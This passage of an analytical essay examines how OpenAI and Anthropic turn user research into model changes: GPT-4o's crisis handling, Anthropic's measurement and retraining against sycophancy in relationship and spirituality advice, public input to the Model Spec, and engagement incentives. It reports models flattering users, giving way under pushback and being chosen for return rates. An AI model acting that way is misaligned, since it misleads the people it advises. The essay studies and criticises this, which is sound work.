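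Two months earlier, users had pressed OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which clinicians now rated as markedly worse with people in distress. Most of those users presumably weren't in distress, so they and the clinicians could both be right about the conversations they knew. The clinicians' ratings are still a strong reason not to let the protests decide how ChatGPT should talk to someone who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts.

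OpenAI had already announced a more drastic measure in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. In the version it tested that month, ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. That leaves users to notice the switch themselves. A company that overrides someone's choice of model for safety reasons should display a notice when it does so.

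Changes of this kind can have side effects, and OpenAI checked for some. On a set of short factual questions, the October model answered 44% correctly, down from 46%, and gave invented answers slightly more often. These losses are small enough to accept if the safety gains are real. In May 2026 the company reported on "safety summaries", a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. In internal tests, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies with and without them. Preference ratings are useful here because they show that a safety measure doesn't spoil ordinary conversations. They can't show whether people in a crisis are better off, and neither can the October figures, which all measure replies rather than what happened to the people who received them.

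### Personal guidance from Claude

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) is the clearest published case of usage analytics leading to new training. Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. A classifier found 37,657 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. A second classifier judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

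Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It might, for example, agree that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing one side, or help a user find romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so sycophantic conversations about relationships were about 3% of the total, or about a third of all the sycophantic ones.

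Anthropic then looked for the cause. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback may well matter, but its frequency explains very little of why sycophancy in relationship conversations was 16 points above average. If pushback raised the sycophancy rate by nine points regardless of topic, six extra points of pushback would add only about half a percentage point. Either pushback affects Claude far more when the subject is a relationship, or most of the problem comes from something else, such as hearing only one side of the story.

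To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships and included the kinds of pressure it had observed, such as users criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. Anthropic used this material in training two models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

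Anthropic tested its new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model received the start of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder to change course. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and sycophancy also fell in other areas. In one conversation, someone asked whether their texts seemed clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

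Anthropic doesn't credit the new training data with the whole improvement, because it changed many other things between the two models. It could isolate the effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in these data. The test also has the same weakness as OpenAI's if Opus 4.6 produced some of the failures in it. The test deliberately puts models under pressure, so it doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 flatters people in ordinary use. To measure that, Anthropic would have to repeat its original count on a new random sample, which its existing tools make easy.

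A test of whether a model gives in to pressure should also include conversations in which the user is right to object. A model that learns to hold its position may refuse to admit a mistake, and someone whose partner really is treating her badly needs an assistant that can agree with her.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so any liking for flattery that users had in common directly influenced the model. Anthropic tested its models on conversations that people shared through the same kind of button and graded the replies by a separate standard, so a thumbs up for a flattering reply did not count in its favour. Other companies would do well to copy Anthropic's approach. Anthropic has also proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude, which would provide the first real evidence of whether less flattering advice serves them better.

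### Public input to the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used people's judgements to revise the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, instead of training models directly on those judgements. The company recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices.

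OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, most of all on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed more on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret, partly because chance alone would produce 50% if the figure counts pairs of replies. The model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so it may have interpreted vague rules in ways people tend to like.

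The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but one researcher can't read the responses of a million people.

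Under one change that OpenAI adopted, the assistant may write persuasive political content "for an unspecified or broad audience" about any topic, politician or party, so it can write a speech for a candidate but not a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities. The wording of the change appears in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, and in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec.

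OpenAI turned down two other requests, at least for the time being, and the October Model Spec still restricts both. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, and a large share wanted the assistant to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI cited the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale as its reason for restricting tailored political content. That is a good reason, because participants judged one reply at a time, and a letter that seems harmless by itself could do damage if a campaign sent a million of them. The company agreed in principle to allow erotica but wanted to work out safeguards first, and in January 2026 it was still developing a version of ChatGPT for adults.

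Of these three proposals, OpenAI adopted the one that clarified an existing rule and held back the two that would have permitted something new, so participants had more influence on the wording of OpenAI's rules than on what they allow. OpenAI also never showed participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that it understood their views. It published the responses, so outsiders can check whether it passed over other changes that had as much support.

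Adding a rule to the Model Spec doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's models will follow it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the company's current models. OpenAI also released tests covering as many of the Spec's rules as possible, and reports that newer models comply better. Part of that improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. To show that the public input changed what ChatGPT does, OpenAI would have to test models from before and after the change on the requests that participants had ranked.

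### Claims that research informs the product

Companies often credit user research with changes they don't specify. In its release notes, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That may well be true, but readers can't tell from this which feedback OpenAI used, how many people gave it, or whether they liked the result. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) lists the Public Record, the interviews with about 81,000 people and its usage studies as ways of listening to the public. It doesn't name any change to Claude resulting from these, though it promises that Anthropic will report publicly on what it does about people's questions.

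A change counts as documented only if there is a published finding, a description of what the company changed because of it, and a measurement of the same behaviour before and after. The guidance study and the work on sensitive conversations meet this standard, with the weaknesses described above. The claim about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 meets about half of it, since OpenAI described the feedback and the new controls but didn't measure whether the controls satisfied the people who had complained.

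A vague claim may still be true, since a company may keep its evidence private to protect users or to avoid helping competitors. But anyone who cites such a claim should treat it as a statement of intent. A team inside the company can do better by keeping a short record of each change: the finding, the date, the rule or training data it led to, and the result of the later measurement.

### The pull towards engagement

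Companies usually earn more from an assistant that people use more often, so they have a motive to read frequent use as satisfaction. According to The Decoder's account of the *New York Times* investigation, daily and weekly return rates became the main measure of ChatGPT's success under Turley. If so, the April 2025 decision was more than an isolated misjudgement, because the company chose the version that did best on its main measure.

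OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the assistant should explain that the free plan may well be enough. In 2026 OpenAI also described a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

These commitments are worth having, but they leave two gaps. Someone has to decide which time spent with the assistant is beneficial, and the company's own records can't settle that, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows. More importantly, a rule about the assistant's goals doesn't govern how the company chooses between versions of it. OpenAI could select a version of GPT-4o because it brought users back, even if no version had that as its goal.

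Companies sometimes act against this commercial interest. OpenAI withdrew an update that had tested well with users, and it trained GPT-5 to encourage people who prefer talking to AI to value human companionship too. Anthropic, which has the same interest, trained Claude to disagree more with people who were pressing it to agree. But some of these steps followed public criticism, and a flattering assistant can also lose a company customers once they notice the flattery. The steps therefore don't prove that either company would accept a lasting loss of use for its users' sake.

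A company could give better evidence by setting its release rules in advance. For example, it might decide not to release any version more sycophantic than the current one, no matter how many more users return to it. If it then published the sycophancy scores and return rates of both released and rejected versions, outsiders could see whether it had ever turned down a more popular version.
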